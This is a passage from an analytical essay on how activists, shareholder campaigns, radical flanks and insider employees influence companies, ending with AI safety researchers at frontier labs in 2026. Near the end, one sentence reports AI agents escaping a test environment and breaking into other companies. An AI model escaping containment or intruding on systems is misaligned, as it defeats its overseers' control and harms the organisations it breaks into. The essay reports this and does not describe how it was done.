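Two cases can't prove that control made the difference. Berg's group also warned of a nearer danger, had higher standing among biologists, and asked only for a temporary delay. A more recent warning helps to separate these explanations. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might escape immune defences. Like Drexler's, the danger was speculative and involved something that could reproduce, and the scientists thought such bacteria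 were at least a decade away. But some of them had been working towards mirror cells and had given it up. Other scientists and funders took the warning seriously, and it became a major subject at the 2025 meeting. The group's detailed technical report and its Nobel laureates helped, but the comparison suggests that people who warn of a remote danger need not be excluded when they are the ones who could create it.

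This kind of control doesn't last. Berg and his colleagues trained students and shared their materials, and within a decade companies employed many people who could do the same experiments. By then a letter from eleven professors could not have stopped the work, and at least one of the original eleven had his own company to protect.

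## Outside pressure: what boycotts, shareholder campaigns and radical groups achieve

Few campaigners can slow a field by stopping their own work, as Berg and his colleagues did in 1974. Most have to make themselves hard for companies to ignore. They organize boycotts, buy a few shares so they can submit proposals at the annual meeting, or block the road outside the head office. Companies often respond with small concessions, such as an annual report on social responsibility or a board committee to oversee the subject.

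Many campaigners regard such responses as symbolic compliance, in which a company signals a commitment by adopting a policy, forming a committee or publishing a report, without changing the underlying practice. Sociologists have long argued that symbolic compliance protects a company from real change, because it requires little of the company and looks like progress, so the pressure subsides. If they are right, a company should be no easier to influence after the gesture, and campaigners should treat a new committee as a small defeat.

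*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) tested this on large American companies. It found that companies making these gestures became more willing to deal with activists than similar companies that did not.

### Scoring 300 companies

McDonnell and colleagues randomly chose 300 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, at some point between 1993 and 2009. They searched news reports and found 210 boycotts against these companies, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. They also collected the proposals on social issues that activist shareholders had submitted.

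Under the rules of the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could submit a proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. Activists almost never win these votes, and directors can usually ignore the result. Of 1,181 proposals to 250 large companies between 2006 and 2014, four won a majority. But a company's handling of a proposal shows how willing it is to deal with activists. The researchers counted a response as positive if the company agreed to act and the activists withdrew the proposal, neutral if the company let shareholders vote, and negative if it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, for permission to leave the proposal out.

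They combined each year's responses into a receptivity score between −1 and 1. If P is the number of positive responses, N the number of negative ones and V the total number of proposals, the score is:

- P(P − N)/V² when P is larger than N
- N(P − N)/V² when N is larger than P
- 0 when they are equal

A company that received five proposals, agreed to three, allowed a vote on one and challenged one would score 3 × 2/25, or 0.24. A company that challenged every proposal would score −1.

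### What reports and committees changed

Each additional boycott or shareholder proposal a company faced in a year was associated with about 16% higher odds of a first report the next year, and about 26% higher odds of a new committee. Few of the reports were direct concessions. Activists submitted 194 proposals asking for a report, but a company published its first report the following year in only three cases.

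The researchers then examined what happened after 77 first reports and 44 new committees. They matched each of these 121 adoptions with a company that had seemed equally likely to take the same step that year but had not. They judged this likelihood from characteristics such as size, press coverage, past receptivity and number of recent challenges. They then compared how the two companies' scores changed from the year before the adoption to the year after.

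The adopters' scores rose by 0.232 relative to the matched companies, about the difference between a company that lets every proposal go to a vote and the example company that agreed to three out of five. However, the matched companies' scores fell by 0.147, so the adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.085. The reports and committees seem to have kept companies open to activists while similar companies were becoming more hostile. The gap was still 0.212 four years after adoption, although fewer companies could be followed for that long.

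McDonnell and colleagues think a report gives critics information they can use against the company, and a committee makes particular directors answerable for a subject they could previously ignore. Brayden King, one of the three researchers, adds in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) that a report often runs to 200 or 300 pages. To produce one, a company has to hire people who know the subject, and they may come to care about it being done properly. No company in the sample stopped publishing its report or abolished its committee.

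Nike, the researchers' main example, for years answered complaints about sweatshops by pointing out that it did not own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, it began auditing its suppliers. In 2001 it published its first social responsibility report and created a board committee. Over about twenty years, it agreed to all but two of its shareholders' social proposals.

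### Receptive companies and safer products

A company can agree to every proposal about disclosure and still sell the same dangerous product. McDonnell and colleagues checked an outside rating of the companies' social performance to rule out the possibility that adopters of reports and committees were simply becoming more responsible. The adopters' ratings did not improve relative to those of the matched companies, which supports the view that the reports and committees themselves made companies more receptive. But the researchers also found no sign that companies behaved better as they became more receptive. The ratings are weak evidence either way, because the researchers had to estimate missing ratings for more than a quarter of the observations.

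Matching also doesn't guard against unmeasured differences between companies the way random assignment does. A new chief executive who wanted peace with the company's critics might both form a committee and accept more proposals. That company could still look just like its match in size, press coverage and past behaviour.

Alternatively, the activists may have changed. If they sent milder proposals to companies with a committee, those companies would accept more of them and score higher. The researchers compare the process to the co-optation Selznick described, with activists slowly gaining a say in the company's decisions. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the activists became less radical in return. A study could test this by having people rate how much each proposal demanded without knowing which company received it.

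The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that symbolic concessions usually shut activists out, but it leaves open whether such concessions lead to safer products. A campaign should probably accept a report or committee if it can keep pressing its main demand. The result may have weakened since 2009. By then about 28% of the companies had a committee and 26% published a report. As these become standard, companies may adopt them because everyone else has, and adoption may be a weaker sign that they are willing to change.

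### What makes a company concede to a boycott

Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* reports King's finding that the typical boycott has little effect on the company's sales, which organizers usually hope to reduce. King wanted to know why companies sometimes give in anyway. King (2011) distinguishes between boycotts' disruption of a company's market and the damage they can do through the media by drawing attention to an accusation.

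The evidence suggests that boycotts work mainly through media coverage. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes King's study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, and a company's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. King's earlier analysis of American boycotts from the same period, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), found that media attention made companies more likely to concede, especially if their reputation had already declined.

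Boycotts of highly admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies not in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired firms. King advises admired companies to concede early in a boycott, before the coverage builds. Large, formal organizations were also better at getting coverage, perhaps because journalists already knew them. This fits Gamson's finding that bureaucratic groups won more often.

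These figures probably overstate how well boycotts work. King studied only boycotts covered by at least one of five national newspapers, and most unreported boycotts presumably fail. The accusation itself may also have caused part of the fall in share prices, since a serious scandal would attract coverage and worry investors even if nobody called for a boycott.

If coverage matters this much, campaigners have a reason to do things that newspapers can't ignore. But the public may then judge other groups with the same cause by the most disruptive campaigners.

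### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's more radical groups help or harm its moderate ones. Haines notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outsiders consider its aims, language and tactics. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they may discredit everyone who shares their cause. It is rarely clear from historical cases which happened. For example, if a group turns to sabotage because its moderate rivals are winning support, the sabotage can appear to have caused the moderates' gains.

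Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to separate cause from effect with two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. The researchers varied the group's aims (better conditions on farms, or an end to all use of animals for food) and its tactics (peaceful marches, or blocking offices and pouring blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks). Everyone then read the same description of a different group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on factory farms.

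Support for this moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the radical tactics, compared with 5.01 among the rest. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change instead of animal rights. The radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate climate group was 73 out of 100 after the radical tactics and 69 after peaceful ones. People were also slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events after the radical tactics.

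Radical aims did not reliably change support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people trust what a group has done more than how it describes itself. The effect of tactics did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

The moderate groups' gains were small, and the radical groups lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times what the moderate group gained. Support for animal rights and climate policies in general did not change. The researchers point out that the design may also have favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups within a few minutes. In ordinary life, people may hear about the groups months apart, and nobody in the experiments tried to convince participants that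 the two were really the same.

### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, a small British group, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, knew about the plan in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again just afterwards.

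*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

The survey linked awareness of Just Stop Oil to support for Friends of the Earth, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. A United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks, and people who followed the news would have heard more about both the protests and the environment. Social Change Lab replies that the conference should also have raised support for climate policies, yet awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to that support. This makes a radical flank effect more likely, but the survey had no comparison group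 of people who had missed the protests. There were also weak signs that people who already disliked environmental groups turned further against climate policies.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025. Just Stop Oil received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but most of it concerned disorder and crime. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of people had heard of the group, but only 17 out of 250 could say roughly what it was demanding. Just 16% of the public viewed it favourably.

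Press coverage of oil and gas licences grew from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge of articles about Just Stop Oil. The Conservative government and the Labour opposition took opposite sides on new licences, and Labour adopted a ban after it won power. Just Stop Oil claimed the ban as its victory when it ended its protests in 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the group helped to make licences a political issue, but say nobody can know whether the parties would have acted differently without it. They found no lasting public turn against climate policy. But ministers cited the group to justify stricter laws against protest, and in 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison.

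### Moderates and radicals in the German press

The newest large test compares two German climate groups. Fridays for Future mostly held authorized marches, while Last Generation blocked traffic without warning and vandalized property. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. The researchers used a language model to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, after checking its ratings against those of human readers.

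Because opinion of Fridays for Future could have changed for many reasons, the researchers compared the effect of recent articles about Last Generation with the effect of recent articles about Fridays for Future itself. In left-leaning outlets, ten more articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable reader comment by 7%, while ten more about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10%. In right-leaning outlets, the same number of additional articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5%, while those about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%.

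News articles also treated the moderates relatively better after coverage of the radicals. This was mainly because repeated coverage of Fridays for Future made later articles less favourable to it, while coverage of Last Generation did not. Readers and editors may get tired of a group that keeps doing the same thing.

None of the benefits lasted. Over longer periods, coverage of Last Generation had no measurable benefit for the moderates in news articles. Among left-leaning commenters, support for Fridays for Future grew half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news articles are more political than most readers, so the left-right split is probably narrower among the general public.

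### When radicals help moderates

Moderates benefit most when the public can easily distinguish them from the radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed those actions gained nothing. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little. So silence may be enough when the difference in tactics is obvious, but endorsing the radicals' actions seems to cancel the benefit.

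Opponents try to make moderates and radicals look the same. A Conservative minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", although Labour's leader had publicly criticized the group. This probably works best on people who already dislike the cause, which would explain why right-leaning German commenters turned against Fridays for Future after reading about Last Generation. Radicals are therefore a greater risk to a movement that needs support from such people, for instance to pass a law with votes from both parties, than to one that needs to motivate its own supporters.

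Researchers also disagree about whether extreme protests harm the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which extreme tactics reduced support for climate policies and did not help a moderate group. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 689 participants between them, in which extreme protests made people dislike the protesters but not the wider movement. Joly, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests without changing their minds about the protesters' goals. Together, these findings suggest that disruptive groups usually make themselves unpopular, while their effect on the rest of the movement is small and depends on the audience.

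All these studies measure public opinion, which matters less to a campaign against a company than to a campaign for a new law. Managers may talk to a moderate group because they want the disruption to end, even if the public's view of the moderates hasn't changed. EDF's agreement with McDonald's came after years of protests against foam boxes by more confrontational activists. No experiment has yet tested how managers respond to a choice between a moderate group and a radical one.

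### What it costs a company to resist

An example with invented numbers shows how these kinds of pressure might affect a company's decision. A company makes a profit of $50 million a year from a new product, and campaigners want a safety change that would cost 10% of that, or $5 million a year. If the company refuses, there is a 40% chance that the campaign will attract national press coverage and the company will lose $15 million that year. Some of that loss would come from lower sales, but most would come from damage to its reputation, which would make it harder to recruit staff and win contracts. The expected cost of refusing is 40% of $15 million, or $6 million, so conceding is cheaper at $5 million.

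The company could also refuse but publish a social responsibility report for $1 million. If the report improves the company's image and reduces the chance of a damaging campaign to 30%, the expected cost is $1 million plus 30% of $15 million. That comes to $5.5 million, still slightly more than conceding would cost.

Now suppose the product succeeds and profits rise tenfold. The safety change still costs 10% of profit, which is now $50 million. A successful campaign would do more damage than before, but neither the number of campaigners nor newspapers' interest has grown tenfold. Suppose the damage rises to $60 million.

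| Per year, invented figures | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the product | $50 million | $500 million |
| Damage if the campaign catches on | $15 million | $60 million |
| Cost of conceding | $5 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost of refusing | $6 million | $24 million |
| Expected cost of refusing and publishing a report | $5.5 million | $19 million |
| Cheapest choice | Concede | Refuse and publish a report |

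The same demand from the same campaigners now produces only symbolic compliance. The campaign would need at least an 83% chance of catching on for conceding to cost its target less than refusing. A more disruptive group might raise the chance of coverage, but the coverage may be about the protesters rather than their demand, as happened with Just Stop Oil.

The result depends on which costs grow with the profits. If the damage and the price of the report also rose tenfold, to $150 million and $10 million, the company would still concede. Conceding would cost $50 million, compared with $55 million for refusing with a report and $60 million for refusing outright. If the report still cost only $1 million, refusing with a report would cost $46 million, slightly less than conceding. King measured the fall in share price as a percentage, which gives some reason to expect the damage to grow in proportion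 to the company's size. A 0.7% fall costs shareholders $7 million at a $1 billion company and $70 million at a $10 billion company. But managers may expect the share price to recover once press coverage ends, whereas the safety change would reduce profits every year.

The kind of demand also matters. If the campaigners asked for a testing laboratory that cost $5 million a year regardless of sales, growth would make that demand easier to win, since $5 million is far less than $19 million. Rich companies should therefore agree fairly readily to demands with a fixed cost and resist those that take a share of every sale.

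The calculation leaves out effects in later years. If McDonnell and colleagues are right, the report will give critics new information and make the company more willing to negotiate, so it may cost the company more than $1 million. Managers may also fear that one concession will attract further demands, which would make them more reluctant to make concessions of any size.

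## Influence through employment: critics who work for the industry

A company can also answer its critics by hiring them. Critics who take jobs there may be able to pursue their aims from inside, because employees attend the meetings where managers settle the company's plans and can refuse to do the work. They may also leave the opposition, because employees usually sign agreements not to reveal what they learn, have less time to campaign, and may come to like the people they used to attack. EDF's Climate Corps fellows left after ten weeks, so they risked much less by disagreeing with their hosts than someone who builds a career in an industry.

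More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have publicly asked for the means to slow AI development. One of the most disputed questions in AI safety is whether such people do more good inside the companies than they would outside. Hackers who went to work for software companies and researchers who joined corporate AI ethics teams faced a similar choice before them.

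### How hackers changed the handling of software flaws

In the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw in a program could report it to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which might publish a vague warning. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw in detail. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that attackers already knew many of the flaws and that administrators needed the details to protect their systems. Opponents thought that it helped attackers and that using it to rush companies into fixing flaws amounted to extortion.

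Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs* that the hackers' main target was Microsoft. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract the scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. Microsoft denied that this was a flaw. That summer some of its employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of its fiercest critics. One critic called the meeting a good first effort, and another nearly walked out. The attacks continued for several more years, and one group released a program that let people take control of Windows computers remotely.

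In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. The company hired several hackers, including Window Snyder, who started a conference where outside hackers could address its engineers. A member of one hacker group described the policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Computer worms had infected hundreds of thousands of machines running Microsoft software in 2001, so customers' losses may have persuaded Gates as much as the hackers' ridicule did.

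The hackers' practice then became a formal procedure. A person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company fixes it, and then the details are published. Microsoft had called this "responsible disclosure", which implied that people who disclosed flaws in other ways were irresponsible. In 2010 it switched to "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". eWeek's *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure* presents the change as an attempt to end the quarrel. Microsoft (2010) promised finders regular updates and target dates. It also accepted that if a company did not respond, finders could publish a limited warning and, if that failed, the full details. Many companies now pay outsiders for reporting flaws, under schemes called bug bounties.

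By the test for co-optation, this was a fair compromise. The hackers gave up immediate publication, and companies began to fix flaws they had once denied. Employment did not silence the movement, because people outside the companies could still find flaws without permission and publish them. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has used the threat of publication since 2014, generally giving companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes.

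The gains were uneven, though. Data & Society's *Bounty everything* (2022) describes many bounty hunters as insecure gig workers. Goerzen and Coleman's full report, *Wearing Many Hats*, adds that members of the profession never agreed on whose security they were supposed to protect.

### Ethics teams without the power to stop a launch

In the late 2010s, large technology companies hired researchers to check whether their AI systems treated people fairly, partly in response to public criticism. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom did this work or had done it. The ethics staff met little open hostility, and engineers often said they were happy to help. But the staff could seldom order a change, so they had to persuade each product team separately.

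Launch dates were the most common obstacle. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model, when a serious change would have meant missing a deadline. Companies also judged employees by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. James (a pseudonym), an intern, had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams.

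Some staff found ways around this. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she had come to help them make a better product. This reframing has the weakness that Stallman saw in open source, since it gives a team no reason to act when the fairer product would sell less well. Dave left his company because he expected to discover a serious problem one day and have to blow the whistle with nobody to protect him.

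Ali and colleagues found that individuals on the teams sometimes improved products, especially when they got involved early, so they don't dismiss the teams as a public relations exercise. But the results depended on personal relationships. A director at a company that academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused to talk, some because of confidentiality agreements. The study may therefore have missed the unhappiest employees, though people with grievances may also have been more willing to take part.

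The best-known conflict took place at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) notes that these models were central to Google's business. Google told the authors the paper was not good enough to publish. Gebru set conditions for removing her name and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. According to The Next Web, Google treated this as a resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her over an email to colleagues.

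Mitchell then searched her own work email for records of alleged discrimination against Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed her, saying she had broken its security rules by copying confidential documents. The dispute was about more than language models, since Gebru had also questioned how Google treated its Black employees, Fortune (2021) reported.

Both women kept up their criticism until they lost their jobs, so neither was co-opted. According to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, Google moved their former team into a new centre for responsible AI, and Gebru founded an independent research institute with more than $3.7 million. The paper appeared at an academic conference, and the dispute made it far better known. Google kept building language models. Its ethics team had been free to criticize many things but had no power to delay the technology the company was counting on.

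### How the AI safety community entered the industry

The AI safety community grew out of a different fear, that AI systems more capable than people might escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. It began to form in the early 2000s, largely on the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its first writers, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, but within a few years he turned it to studying the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Many recruits and donors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.

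Drexler's supporters had few laboratories, but people worried about AI founded some of the leading AI laboratories. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2021 several researchers left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders and started Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. Anthropic raised $580 million the next year, most of it from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then a major donor to effective altruism and later went to prison for fraud. People with ties to the movement also sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

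In a 2024 study of how the AI safety community built a research field, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors identified four practices that sustained the field: online forums combined with career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers that circulated on the same forums, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom in a university club, join a forum, get career advice there and take a job at an AI company. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, their ideas reached officials through several routes. The study describes these practices well but does not measure how much influence they produced.

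People in such a close network can also share the same mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) discusses Ahmed's study and the risk of a monoculture, in which everyone learns from the same sources. In a pilot check of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems' aims compatible with people's), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person assessed it, but such citations are still unlikely to be common. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that because the field developed outside universities, it avoided some of academia's bad habits and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Employment adds to the difficulty because a company can decide what its researchers may publish.

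### The argument for working inside

The case for taking a job at a frontier AI company rests on five claims:

1. Companies will build the technology whether or not worried people help them.
2. People inside a company can change its decisions.
3. Their help does not speed the technology up so much that it outweighs the gain in safety.
4. Pay and colleagues do not bend their judgement.
5. If they left, their replacements would care less.

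Several companies and at least two countries are competing to build more capable AI. Defenders of working at AI companies argue that if the most careful company slowed down, a less careful one would take the lead. They add that public shaming mostly hurts the companies that respond to it. Critics reply that the race was not always inevitable. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Google's leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

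The claim was therefore doubtful in 2019 but is much stronger now that AI brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. Commercialization strengthened it, and the people who believed it helped bring that about. The claim also doesn't specify when the technology will arrive, and a two-year delay could help a great deal if researchers used the time well.

In *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that making ChatGPT or Google's Gemini safer does more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses. He thought researchers worried about safety might achieve more by staying at their companies, or even joining Google, than by repeatedly leaving to found new ones. Insiders can also test models before release and informally tell colleagues what worries them.

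But critics who work for a company tend to lose influence, Lambert explained, because new models cost so much that the company has to look normal to investors, who expect it to launch products on time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had come second to products. The ethics teams had the same experience, so the claim that critics can influence a company from within holds best for changes that don't delay a launch.

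The claim that safety-focused employees do not speed up the technology has the worst record. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and others published a method in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. They wanted to make AI follow human wishes, but the method also made language models much more pleasant to use, which helped turn them into a product. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT. Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. GPT-3 instead encouraged other laboratories to build large models of their own.

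Defenders answer that somebody would have found these methods anyway, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study. The second point is fair, but it justifies some jobs better than others. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour probably speeds up development very little, while making training more efficient speeds it up a lot. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity within effective altruism, has listed both kinds of job at AI companies. After a critic complained, it removed one engineering post at OpenAI and kept most of the others.

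Money may bias the judgement of critics who work for the industry. Top researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it in shares that lose value if the company slows down. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

One way to look for the effect is to compare insiders with similar people outside. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks says that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Two people are weak evidence, and Anthropic attracts worried researchers in the first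 place. But if pay affects anything, it may affect what people do more than what they believe, since many employees think the work could kill everyone and continue to do it.

Defenders of working in the industry expect a company to fill an empty post with someone less careful. This is plausible for engineers but less convincing for safety researchers, because so many people now want those jobs. Transformer reports that applications to one training programme have grown about twentyfold.

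The claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these researchers can change decisions. A researcher who is easy to replace has little power to change anything, and if the company can't replace them, their leaving would slow the work down. Both claims can hold if the company could replace a researcher's technical skill but not their concern about safety, or if finding a successor would take a year. But people who rely on both claims should be able to say which of these applies to them.

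Together, the claims are a reasonable argument for taking jobs that involve testing models or deciding whether to release them, provided the holder would resign if overruled on something serious, but a weak argument for taking jobs that mainly make models more capable.

### Why scarce skills give leverage

An employee's influence depends partly on how much their departure would hurt the company. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used research on labour disputes to explain why AI researchers had won several conflicts with their employers. That research defines bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side if the two fail to agree, and to avoid or withstand harm oneself. A researcher who resigns can find another well-paid job within weeks, while the company may need months to find a replacement.

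| What affects bargaining power | Belfield's view in 2020 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Helps staff: services need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity | Little change expected |
| Rules of bargaining | Hurts staff: few unions, many confidentiality agreements | Legal and financial help for staff, new labour laws |
| How the company works | Helps staff: it depends on rare skills | A shift from research to routine work |
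| The job market | Helps staff: demand exceeds supply | More graduates, unless demand grows as fast |
| Willingness to act together | Helps staff: many know each other and share values | A larger and less united workforce |

In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

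The clearest success came at Google in 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and within about two months Google said it would not renew the contract. Google and the Pentagon had thought the decision was theirs alone, but Belfield describes the staff as veto players, people who must agree before a change can happen.

Even so, the victory didn't last. Google published principles that ruled out weapons work but dropped that pledge in 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist the same pressure. OpenAI signed a contract with the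 Pentagon anyway. Employees who can block work at one company have less influence when the customer can go to another, and staff at both would have had to refuse.

Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, sympathized with the activists, and the paper mostly covers disputes they won. But it also describes what could weaken them, which makes it useful for understanding what happened in 2026.

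### Letters and resignations in 2026

According to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within days of each other in February 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The total later reached 1,324 and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz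 points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asked for preparations and did not call for a slowdown now. Unlike the Maven letter, which had told one employer to give up one contract, it also asked nothing of the companies themselves, which helps explain why people who run them could sign it.

Jacob Coxon went further in September. After three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he resigned with a public statement that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to PBS, he accused both of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but had persuaded themselves that they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which made it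 hard to accuse him of profiting from either side.

Resignations of this kind had become fairly common. This one differed, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, because Hubinger and Marks publicly backed parts of Coxon's account while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon could speak freely because he had left, and readers had more reason to believe him when people with current knowledge agreed.

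By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

Bengio had already created one alternative, a nonprofit called LawZero that aims to build safer AI away from commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million, less than some companies have offered a single researcher. If enough people left the companies at once, the companies would lose skills they need and might face a real delay. But they would also lose the employees who could confirm a colleague's next warning. Threatening to leave may give employees more influence than leaving, as long as people leave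 often enough for managers to believe the threat.

The best evidence that staff changed company policy comes from *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from 2 October. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, after some researchers had openly criticized the group. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees said they had helped bring about this change. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

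Employees have a reason to claim credit, but a source close to the Trump administration, who had no reason to flatter them, also complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source may have had some reason to exaggerate. OpenAI instead attributed its positions to how quickly its technology is advancing.

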